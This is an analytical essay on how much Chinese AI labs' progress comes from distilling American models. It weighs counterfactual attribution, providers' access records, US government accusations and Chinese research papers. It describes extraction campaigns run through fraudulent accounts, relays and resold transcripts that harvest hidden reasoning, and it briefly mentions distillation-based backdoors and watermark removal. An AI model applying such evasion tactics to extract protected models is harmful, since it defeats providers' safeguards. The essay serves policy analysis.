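# How much of a follower AI lab's progress comes from distillation

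## What it means to credit a lab's progress to distillation

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its larger Gemini models into Gemini Flash, a line of small, cheap models. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave this example in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

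In 2025 and 2026 American companies, and later the US government, accused several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba, of training on the outputs of competitors' models. In this dispute, that practice has come to be called "distillation". The accused are follower labs, meaning that their models reach a given level of capability after those of the frontier labs, whose models are among the most capable at the time. Follower labs also have much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI. Yet the followers have stayed within months of the leaders, and observers disagree about how much of that is due to distillation.

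During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. It does this partly by training the model to imitate worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. When software can check whether the result is correct, as in mathematics and much of programming, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Models trained this way usually write out their reasoning step by step, in a reasoning trace, before they answer. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, so developers often train it first on a set of worked examples, called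 cold-start data. A rival's model can supply those examples, and it can also grade the model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

### Two techniques under one name

The term "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The three Google researchers wanted to compress a large model, or several models, into one small enough to serve many users. They trained the small model (the student) on all the probabilities that the original (the teacher) assigned, including those for wrong answers. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good image classifier assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times larger than it assigns "carrot". These ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises that is missing from the label "car" alone.

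Because such probabilities are often too small to affect training, Hinton and colleagues flattened them. A network produces a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and raising it brings the probabilities closer together. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher to match the teacher's flattened probabilities, then runs at $T = 1$ after training.

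In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Even when the examples used for this training contained no 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the researchers corrected one setting.

A customer of a commercial AI model can't do this, because companies sell access through an application programming interface (API) that returns text and withholds the full probabilities. Nathan Lambert makes this point in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert describes today's practice as a kind of synthetic data, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to predict them. Epoch AI goes further and calls the current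 use of "distillation" an abuse of terminology.

The two techniques are closer than that suggests, though. Each word of the teacher's text is a draw from its probabilities. If $p(y)$ is the teacher's probability for a word $y$ and $q(y)$ the student's, then training on words drawn from the teacher at a temperature of 1 minimises, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log q(y)\right] = -\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$$

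and the right-hand side is what a student minimises when it has the full probabilities. Text is therefore a noisy sample of the same target, and the student needs many more examples to learn as much. Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. Most American providers keep the reasoning trace from users, or show only a summary, so a customer gets the conclusion without the working. Google's Gemini models at first displayed their traces and soon stopped, probably, in Lambert's view, for fear of distillation.

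A lab that distils with either technique still has to train its own model. Toner describes the benefit as a chance to speed up or skip certain phases of that work. By contrast, a thief who copied the file of numbers that make up a trained model would have all its abilities at once.

### Three questions

Public debate tends to treat these as one question:

1. Did the lab query a rival's model?
2. Did the answers enter the training of the lab's own model?
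3. How much capability did they add?

Answering yes to any of these questions leaves the next one open. Labs may also query a rival's model for other reasons, such as writing code or seeing how their own product compares. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list help from American models in doing the work as a separate benefit from distillation. Many Chinese users reach American models through relays known as transfer stations, which mask where a request came from. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the US think tank SCSP, points out that the presence of a relay doesn't prove that every customer behind it is distilling.

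How much training on a teacher's outputs improves the student's capabilities is just as uncertain. Lambert writes in Interconnects that researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs made the student worse, and that the number of exchanges is "a pretty crude way to measure impact". The benefit also varies. A lab with no training pipeline for some skill can gain a great deal from a quick round of distillation in that area, while much other use of a rival's model consists of cleaning and reworking data the lab already had.

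Answers to the third question vary widely. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, argue from the scale and sophistication of the querying that distillation is the "core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. This argument goes directly from the first question to the third. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor and says public information doesn't show how large its role is. Lambert, who stresses that reinforcement learning runs on the student's own attempts, "wouldn't say it is a crucial factor". Epoch AI takes a position between these, tentatively guessing that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in computing by a factor of several.

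### The model nobody built

Crediting distillation with part of a model's capability means claiming that the lab's model would have been less capable without a rival's outputs. Epidemiologists have long reasoned about causes in this way. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a case of disease as something without which the case either would not have occurred at all or "would not have occurred until some later time". The second half of that definition suits follower labs well, because few people doubt that DeepSeek or Moonshot would eventually have reached today's level without distillation.

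The contribution of distillation is then a difference between two capabilities:

$$C = Y_{\text{actual}} - Y_{\text{without}}$$

To put it in months takes one more definition. The release lag is the time between a frontier model's release and the release of a follower model that matches it on a stated measure. The lead erased is the lag expected without distillation minus the lag observed:

$$E = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{observed}}$$

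Suppose a follower lab matches a frontier model 7 months after its release, but would have needed 11 months without any rival's outputs. Distillation has then cut the frontier lab's lead from 11 months to 7, or by 36%. The 11 months is made up, but 7 is realistic, since Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch measures the lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score.

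Suppose a lab matches a frontier model 7 months after its release. Release dates show only that lag, not how long the lab would have needed without distillation. If it would have needed 7 months anyway, distillation saved no time, and if it would have needed 20, distillation saved 13. The published record looks the same in either case, so a narrowing gap on a benchmark chart can't show how much distillation contributed. As SCSP puts it, "Convergence does not establish causation." Even the observed lag depends on which models are compared. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, lists three American models that came out 7, 37 and 49 days before Moonshot's Kimi K3, and K3's lag depends on which of them, if any, it really equals.

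If the best score rises steadily by $r$ points a month, a contribution of $C$ points on a given release date shortens the follower's lag by $C/r$ months. At 1.5 points a month, the 4 months in the example correspond to 6 points. Analysts also express such gains as a compute multiplier, the factor by which a method cuts the FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run) needed for a given capability. A method that reaches the same score with a third of the FLOP has a multiplier of three.

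$Y_{\text{without}}$ is hard to determine because it depends on what the lab would have done instead of distilling. Hinton and colleagues could measure distillation's contribution directly because they trained the small network both with and without it. The distilled network made 72 fewer errors, which closed about nine tenths of the gap to the teacher. But the network trained without distillation had no regularisation, the usual techniques that keep a network from memorising its training examples. Ordinary regularisation would probably have removed some of those 72 errors.

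A lab cut off from a rival's model would look for substitutes. It might turn to another company's model or one whose weights are public, pay people to write examples, or use its own chips to generate the data. In Interconnects, Lambert describes API access as a way for labs with more money than chips to get, in effect, more computing power. On that view, distillation partly provides computation that the lab could have done itself with better hardware. An estimate of distillation's contribution will be too high if it assumes the lab would have gone without the data.

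### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

People who argue about distillation often want to know what percentage of a lab's progress came from copying and what percentage from its own research. Such percentages can mislead even when every number behind them is right. The table gives invented capability scores for a lab with and without a set of distilled examples and a strong reinforcement learning system.

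| What the lab has | Neither helps alone | Each helps a little alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 140 | 140 |
| Distilled examples only | 140 | 142 |
| Strong reinforcement learning only | 140 | 144 |
| Both | 150 | 150 |

In the middle column, the distilled examples serve only as cold-start data for reinforcement learning. Without them, the model never solves a problem and so never earns a reward. If it trains on the examples but skips reinforcement learning, it learns what good reasoning looks like, but its score doesn't improve. The whole 10-point gain disappears if either is removed, so a critic can truthfully credit all of it to distillation, and the lab can truthfully credit all of it to its own reinforcement learning.

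The right-hand column is less extreme. Without the distilled examples, the score falls from 150 to 144, a loss of 6 points, or 60% of the gain. Without reinforcement learning, it falls to 142, a loss of 8 points, or 80% of the gain. These shares add up to 140% because both include 4 points that appear only when the lab has both the examples and reinforcement learning. The examples alone add 2 points, and reinforcement learning alone adds 4. Splitting the shared 4 points evenly would credit distillation with 4 points and reinforcement learning with 6, which add up to the full gain of 10. But that split would mislead a government deciding whether to block distillation, because blocking it would lower this lab's score by 6 points.

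Contributions can also add up to less than 100%. If a lab trains on the outputs of two American models, either of which would have been enough, losing one would not reduce its progress, so each model's measured contribution is zero. Losing both might still reduce the lab's progress a great deal. One company's estimate of how much its own model contributed is therefore a poor guide to how much distillation has contributed overall.

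In epidemiology, the shares of a disease attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%, because one case can have several causes. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate is 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. If the same people didn't smoke it would be 3, and if they didn't drink it would be 4. Smoking therefore accounts for 75% of the cases and alcohol for 67%. Rothman and Greenland also describe a dispute from the 1970s, when government scientists attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Opponents added up the shares for smoking, diet and alcohol and objected that much less than 40% was left over, wrongly assuming that the shares couldn't total more than 100%. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) traces the same assumption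 through a famous 1981 table of the causes of cancer, whose entries came to 97%. In a 1985 version, one of its authors added a line giving the total as "200 or more".

Both sides of the distillation debate tend to treat evidence of invention and evidence of distillation as if one counted against the other. DeepSeek's published inventions would be just as important if it had trained on American models' outputs, but they don't show that it gained little from those models.

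Comparing labs can also hide the effect of something they all do. Rothman and Greenland describe yellow shanks, a trait that appears in chickens that have certain genes and also eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed, concludes that the trait comes from the diet. If every follower lab distils, the differences among them will reflect their chips and engineers, and distillation will seem to explain nothing, even if they all depend on it heavily.

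### Other explanations for a close follower

A follower can also come close to the frontier, or produce a model that resembles a leader's, for other reasons:

- Labs draw on the same data. They collect much of the same public web, and some buy from the same suppliers. tilmanr and Schaeffer mention purchases of American reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks. Data can also leak: Toner told the senators that hackers had just taken four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American AI companies.
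- The web itself now contains a great deal of text that AI models wrote. Researchers call its presence in training data contamination. A lab can absorb a rival's phrasing this way without ever querying the rival's model. Such text is still a rival's output in the literal sense, so any estimate of $Y_{\text{without}}$ has to specify whether it removes the contamination as well.
- Methods spread through papers and through the mere knowledge that something works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, as Epoch AI notes.
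- The lab may have made advances of its own, including ones that frontier labs later adopt.
- Researchers change employers. Toner observes that a valuable training secret may fit in a single sentence, and that such secrets often cross between companies and countries in the heads of the people who know them.
- The lab may have more chips than outsiders believe, whether it smuggled them or rented them through cloud services abroad. What looks like a gain from distillation would then be partly an error about computing power.

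The effect of distillation is especially hard to separate from that of chips, because API access can substitute for hardware to a considerable extent. Anthropic, one of the accusers, attributes China's closeness to the frontier to both distillation and evasion of US export controls, and suggests that acting against both might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It gives no figure for distillation alone.

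## Access records: what providers and governments say was taken

A company that sells access to an AI model can see the account, network address and payment card behind each request, and it can usually read both the request and the answer. Most accusations against Chinese labs rely on such records, which are the most direct evidence that a lab queried a rival's model. Outsiders can't inspect the records and have only the accusing companies' summaries and statements from US agencies, which may also draw on unpublished intelligence.

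### The accusations

The dispute began with R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, released in January 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft soon claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence", according to O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026).

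OpenAI gave more detail on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to a Reuters story carried by The News, OpenAI wrote that it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting round its access restrictions, and that it knew employees had developed code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI called the practice an effort to "free-ride" on American labs. The same month, Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, which Lawfare compares with Anthropic's much larger figures.

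Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three labs: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic said it had high confidence in each attribution, citing network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the lab was still training the model it was collecting the data for. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

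The US government also made this accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo to federal agencies that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The government plans to share intelligence about these campaigns with American companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

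According to a report on Euronext, Anthropic also accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of generating over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. It made the accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June.

On 22 July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios alleged that the lab had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left Moonshot enough time to do this.

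The broadest accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). They wrote that since at least late 2024 the six had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. For each lab, they listed American models and the skills it had sought from them, such as software engineering or mathematics. They also repeated the claim that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3.

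Two days later, Anthropic reported much higher counts in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, showing them Claude's answers, and saving exchanges for training. It also described campaigns by Zhipu and Xiaomi.

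Anthropic's report, however, gives little support to the government's claim about Kimi K3. Anthropic says that only one of its misuse cases, an instance of distillation, involved its Fable and Mythos-class models. The report describes only one attempt on Fable, which Zhipu made and then abandoned. Most of the Moonshot traffic it describes went to Opus, another line of Claude models. Moonshot may still have obtained Fable's outputs through a route that Anthropic did not see or chose not to describe, but Anthropic, which is best placed to confirm the claim, has not done so publicly.

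### The replies

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. SCSP reports that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about supplying chips.

China's government has answered more fully. O'Brien reports that after the April memo, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the ministry responded similarly to the September advisory, crediting the country's progress to "high-level scientific and technological self-reliance".

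In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Commerce Ministry responds to the Kimi K3 accusation by saying that the accusers have no actual evidence. It says they also ignore the short interval between the American and Chinese releases and the Chinese models that already lead the world in some respects. The ministry adds that many American companies distil Chinese models, so threatening sanctions is a double standard. CSET points out that the ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

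The charge of hypocrisy, even if fair, is irrelevant to what Moonshot did. The complaint about evidence is stronger, and researchers outside the Chinese government made it too. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that some pointed to the lack of evidence and others to K3's technical innovations. But the complaint applies more to Kratsios's statement about K3 than to Anthropic's reports, which give dates, counts and some of the grounds for attribution. Neither ministry addressed those details in the replies quoted here.

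### From exchanges to tokens

An exchange is one request and the model's answer to it. Developers measure training data in tokens, which are pieces of text a little shorter than an English word on average. Judging how much text was taken therefore requires guessing how long each exchange was.

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert guessed how many tokens the February figures represent. Moonshot and MiniMax together account for 16.4 million exchanges. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that is 164 to 410 billion tokens, which Lambert rounds to between 150 and 400 billion. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, had about 20 billion tokens of worked examples for its post-training, and he considers a set ten times larger "very reasonable". He concludes that the two labs took enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

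Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges barely amount to a substantive experiment and would have a negligible effect on its next model. Lambert also thinks they were probably the work of a small team that much of the lab didn't know about.

The table applies Lambert's range to all of Anthropic's counts. The daily averages assume that the traffic was spread evenly over each period.

| Lab | Period | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
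|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February | 150,000 | Unknown | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February | 3.4 million | Unknown | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February | 13 million | Unknown | 130–325 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | 4–10 billion |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 | 288–720 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
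| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 230–575 billion |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | 121–303 billion |

Lambert's reading of DeepSeek was reasonable in February, but the July figure makes it outdated. In two weeks, DeepSeek generated about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had reported in February, which is enough to matter by Lambert's own standard.

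The token figures are much less reliable than the counts. If the average exchange ran to 1,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have taken about 16 billion tokens in February, less than Olmo 3's set. Converting exchanges to tokens is even harder for agentic work, because each step of a long programming task is usually a separate request that includes the whole conversation up to that point. A 50-step session then produces 50 exchanges but only one worked example for the lab, and most of the tokens are repeats. Much of Alibaba's traffic involved such tasks, so the trillions of tokens in its row probably include a lot of repetition.

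The phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" in the government's advisory is too vague to be useful. It could mean 5 billion tokens (a quarter of Olmo 3's set) or 400 billion.

The counts depend on what Anthropic detected. Its two figures for Alibaba overlap in May and early June, so they can't be added. If the earlier figure was complete, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place by 5 June. That leaves at least 122 million for the following eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its querying around the time Anthropic accused it, or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed. SCSP advises treating all the figures it collected from the February and June disclosures as lower bounds, and as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

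### What the exchanges were for

A count of exchanges combines uses that contribute to a model in very different ways. The most valuable exchanges for training are probably those in which Claude wrote out its normally hidden reasoning. Anthropic says Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all obtained such reasoning, and that Alibaba used it to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

Other exchanges gave the labs no new text to imitate. In February Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. Lambert thought DeepSeek's access was too scattered for it to have been feeding the scores into a live reinforcement learning run. Some labs also had Claude clean text they had already collected. Most of Zhipu's exchanges were for this, so the count may include the same reasoning twice, once when Zhipu extracted it and again when Zhipu cleaned it.

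Some of the traffic consisted of customer requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude. Over one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000, or about 30,000 a day, compared with an average of 250,000 a day for all the traffic Anthropic attributes to the lab between May and July. Claude's answers to these requests improve Kimi only if Moonshot also trains on them, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of them. The forwarding also makes Kimi's quality harder to judge, because some customers who thought they were using Kimi were using Claude. Testers who run a model's published weights on their own machines avoid this problem.

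The labs' engineers also used Claude for ordinary engineering work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's staff used it to build internal infrastructure, create practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and work on the design of new models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyse software. This kind of use can generate a lot of traffic without putting any of Claude's text into a model. In a hypothetical lab, a thousand engineers whose coding agents each sent 500 requests a day would produce 46 million exchanges in three months, so a total in the tens of millions doesn't by itself imply distillation.

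Anthropic's case therefore rests on the pattern of the requests as well as their number. A lab building a training set sends variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. Ordinary programming work doesn't follow this pattern, and a one-off evaluation may use a standard set of questions but doesn't need to repeat them at that scale. Still, the pattern doesn't separate these uses perfectly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by O'Brien, compares finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Anthropic's September report doesn't break down the 151 million exchanges by purpose, so outsiders can't tell how many of them produced training examples.

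A lab's ordinary use of a model can also show the provider what the lab does with the answers it collects, which a bare list of queries can't. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used Claude to write the software for its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic doesn't say whether it learned from similar requests that Claude's reasoning went into Qwen.

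### What one provider's records miss

Chinese labs reach American models through resellers, relays, cloud platforms, and subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers. Relays mix traffic from many customers. Some accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

A lab can obtain a rival's outputs without sending any requests, because some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought such transcripts for its pipeline. These conversations appear in the provider's records under the original users, who may have been in another country and unaware of the sale. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reselling business through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The business offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created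 it to harvest conversations, which is plausible, though reselling popular models can also be profitable.

Each provider also has records only for its own models. In one of Zhipu's campaigns, the main teacher was another American company's model, and Zhipu used Claude mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic's records would show the grading, but most of the material Zhipu wanted to learn from would be in the other company's records. The advisory's list of Moonshot's teachers includes GPT-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Anyone who runs it on their own chips leaves no record with OpenAI.

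The totals may overstate the amount of training data because they include grading, cleaning and repetition, but they may also understate it because they leave out purchased transcripts, other providers and anything that went undetected. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### From "sheer scale" to "critical core"

The NSA, CISA and FBI draw a much stronger conclusion: the "sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication" indicate that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. That would follow if labs that didn't depend on distillation had no reason to query on such a scale.

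Even labs with only a modest interest in distillation have reason to collect millions of exchanges, because each one costs little. Buying answers is often cheaper than producing equivalent data, and the agencies say that the companies cut their costs by buying subscriptions in bulk. The labs' effort is better evidence than the number of exchanges that they valued the answers, since organising thousands of accounts and replacing banned ones takes staff and carries some legal and political risk. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests that it valued having the best available teacher. But a lab can place a high value on the extra improvement a teacher provides and still be able to do most of its work without one.

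The agencies also don't say how much other data Moonshot used, how much of the Claude text it kept after filtering, or how much training on that text improved the model. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell from the amount of text taken whether it was the core of Moonshot's post-training.

The agencies' judgments of how much each lab relied on distillation also don't track the number of exchanges. In February Anthropic attributed about 87 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, yet the advisory describes distillation as the core of both companies' strategies. The agencies name the models StepFun queried but give no volume. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July 2026 can't show that it depended on distillation for V3 and R1, the models whose training the advisory discusses, because both came out about a year and a half earlier. Several of the American models that the advisory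 lists as their teachers also came out after R1. The agencies also claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data, but supporting that claim would require a figure for the omitted cost.

In the White House's April memo, Kratsios gave a lower estimate of what distillation achieves. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He argued that they let foreign companies release products that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. If those products match only partly, distillation has narrowed the real gap by less than benchmark scores suggest. The two documents are compatible, since a lab might build its whole strategy on a method that works only moderately well. But in that case, we can infer little about how much capability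 distillation adds from its importance to the strategy.

Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have mattered, because a limited set of cold-start examples may be enough to make reinforcement learning work. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the labs harvested. This is the most relevant claim in any of the disclosures because it concerns how the exchanges affect a student model. But Anthropic didn't disclose the size of the gain, the student model or the alternative data in the comparison, so the claim can't yet support a figure for Qwen or Kimi.

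Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an essay in favour of sanctions on the labs, takes the scale and persistence of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is valuable to them, but accepts that the public record doesn't show how central it is to any one lab's development. The September advisory came later, and its published reasoning doesn't show this either. The essay supports a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April. The bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign companies had extracted capabilities from American models, and another 30 to report to Congress. The essay expects this process to produce, among other benefits, a finding on the role distillation plays in building each lab's models.

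## Training disclosures, papers and job notices

A provider's records show what answers it sent to a customer, but rarely what the customer did with them. The people who trained the student model know, and some have published accounts. Research papers often name the teacher, the student and the number of examples, which establishes whether a rival's outputs were used to train that particular student. But most of these papers describe small research models, while the dispute is about flagships such as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

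### Reuters' review of 300 documents

In November 2026 Reuters published a review of over 300 Chinese documents, including research papers, patents, job notices, company disclosures and government papers. It also interviewed a former Alibaba engineer, a US official and others, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Researchers were using American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Companies then developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared material for training smaller Chinese models.

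Reuters gives details of three papers:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.
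- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. The plans helped train a smaller model to organise such work.

None of these papers shows that a lab trained its flagship on American models' outputs. The Shanghai team trained Qwen2.5-72B further after Alibaba had released it, so its paper contains no information about Alibaba's own data. The Alibaba paper comes closer, because the company's own researchers report training Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs, but those models were smaller and the work was about covering more languages. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which all came later.

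DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in two weeks of July are also about 2,400 times as many as the o1 answers the Shanghai team selected. A university project can show that a few thousand examples are enough to train on, but not what a company does with millions.

Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation, mainly to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. The government documents don't instruct companies to distil American models. A factory that shrinks a large Chinese model to run on its own machines is following this policy without using a rival's outputs. Growth in distillation across Chinese industry is therefore poor evidence of growth in the practice American companies complain about.

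The number of documents also can't show how common distillation is. A search for papers about distillation finds only teams that distil and write about it. It misses teams that don't distil and teams that distil without disclosing it. Reuters had to rely on interviews to gauge the size of the effect, and the people it spoke to disagreed. The US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters gave no measurement to support either view.

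### The Jamestown study

In August 2026, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published a study of dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers. Much of the work in those papers comes from researchers with ties to the military, the defence industry or state research academies. Cheung argues in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that the researchers set out to acquire Western models' reasoning abilities.

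The clearest examples of distillation involve narrow tasks. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a police counterterrorism laboratory, used OpenAI's InstructGPT to write eight responses to each question. They corrected the weaker ones by hand and reported that training on the results greatly improved their model. Members of a military unit distilled GPT-3.5 into small models that summarise computer code, and found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between GPT-3.5's summaries and those of one of the small models. Another team distilled Claude into a classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media. A small model can match a large one at summarising code and still be far behind it at almost everything else, so these results are of little help in understanding how a lab might catch up with the frontier in general.

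Cheung's claims about concealment need more care. He claims that researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China wanted to make distillation harder to detect, but the paper cited for this is about federated learning, in which many participants jointly train one shared model. The paper describes how a participant could use distillation to plant a backdoor in that model without other participants noticing. That has nothing to do with hiding that a model learned from a rival's outputs. A second paper, on removing watermarks while keeping the teacher's abilities, is more relevant. Its footnote leads to an unrelated title, but three footnotes seem to have been swapped by mistake, since each title fits one of the other two claims.

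Cheung points out that Chinese journals publish work one to two years after researchers do it, so the papers describe experiments on the frontier models of 2023 and 2024. On this view, they show the least that China can do now. That is reasonable as a claim about know-how, since a leading lab can presumably do whatever a military unit managed two years earlier, but it doesn't show that the lab did it or that its flagship model depended on it. Cheung opens the study by calling distillation "essential to the rise" of Chinese models but concludes that its role is "not decisive". Cheung doesn't estimate how a leading Chinese model would have performed without a rival's outputs.

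An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents also found military researchers training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Reuters and Jamestown studied much the same kind of literature, so their agreement adds little evidence about the commercial labs.

### What technical reports leave out

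Labs usually publish a technical report with a major model. In it, they typically describe the model's design, training stages and benchmark scores, and often mention that they used synthetic data. To judge how much distillation contributed, a reader would also need to know which models generated that data, how much of it the lab kept after filtering, which training stage used it and how the model performed when trained without it.

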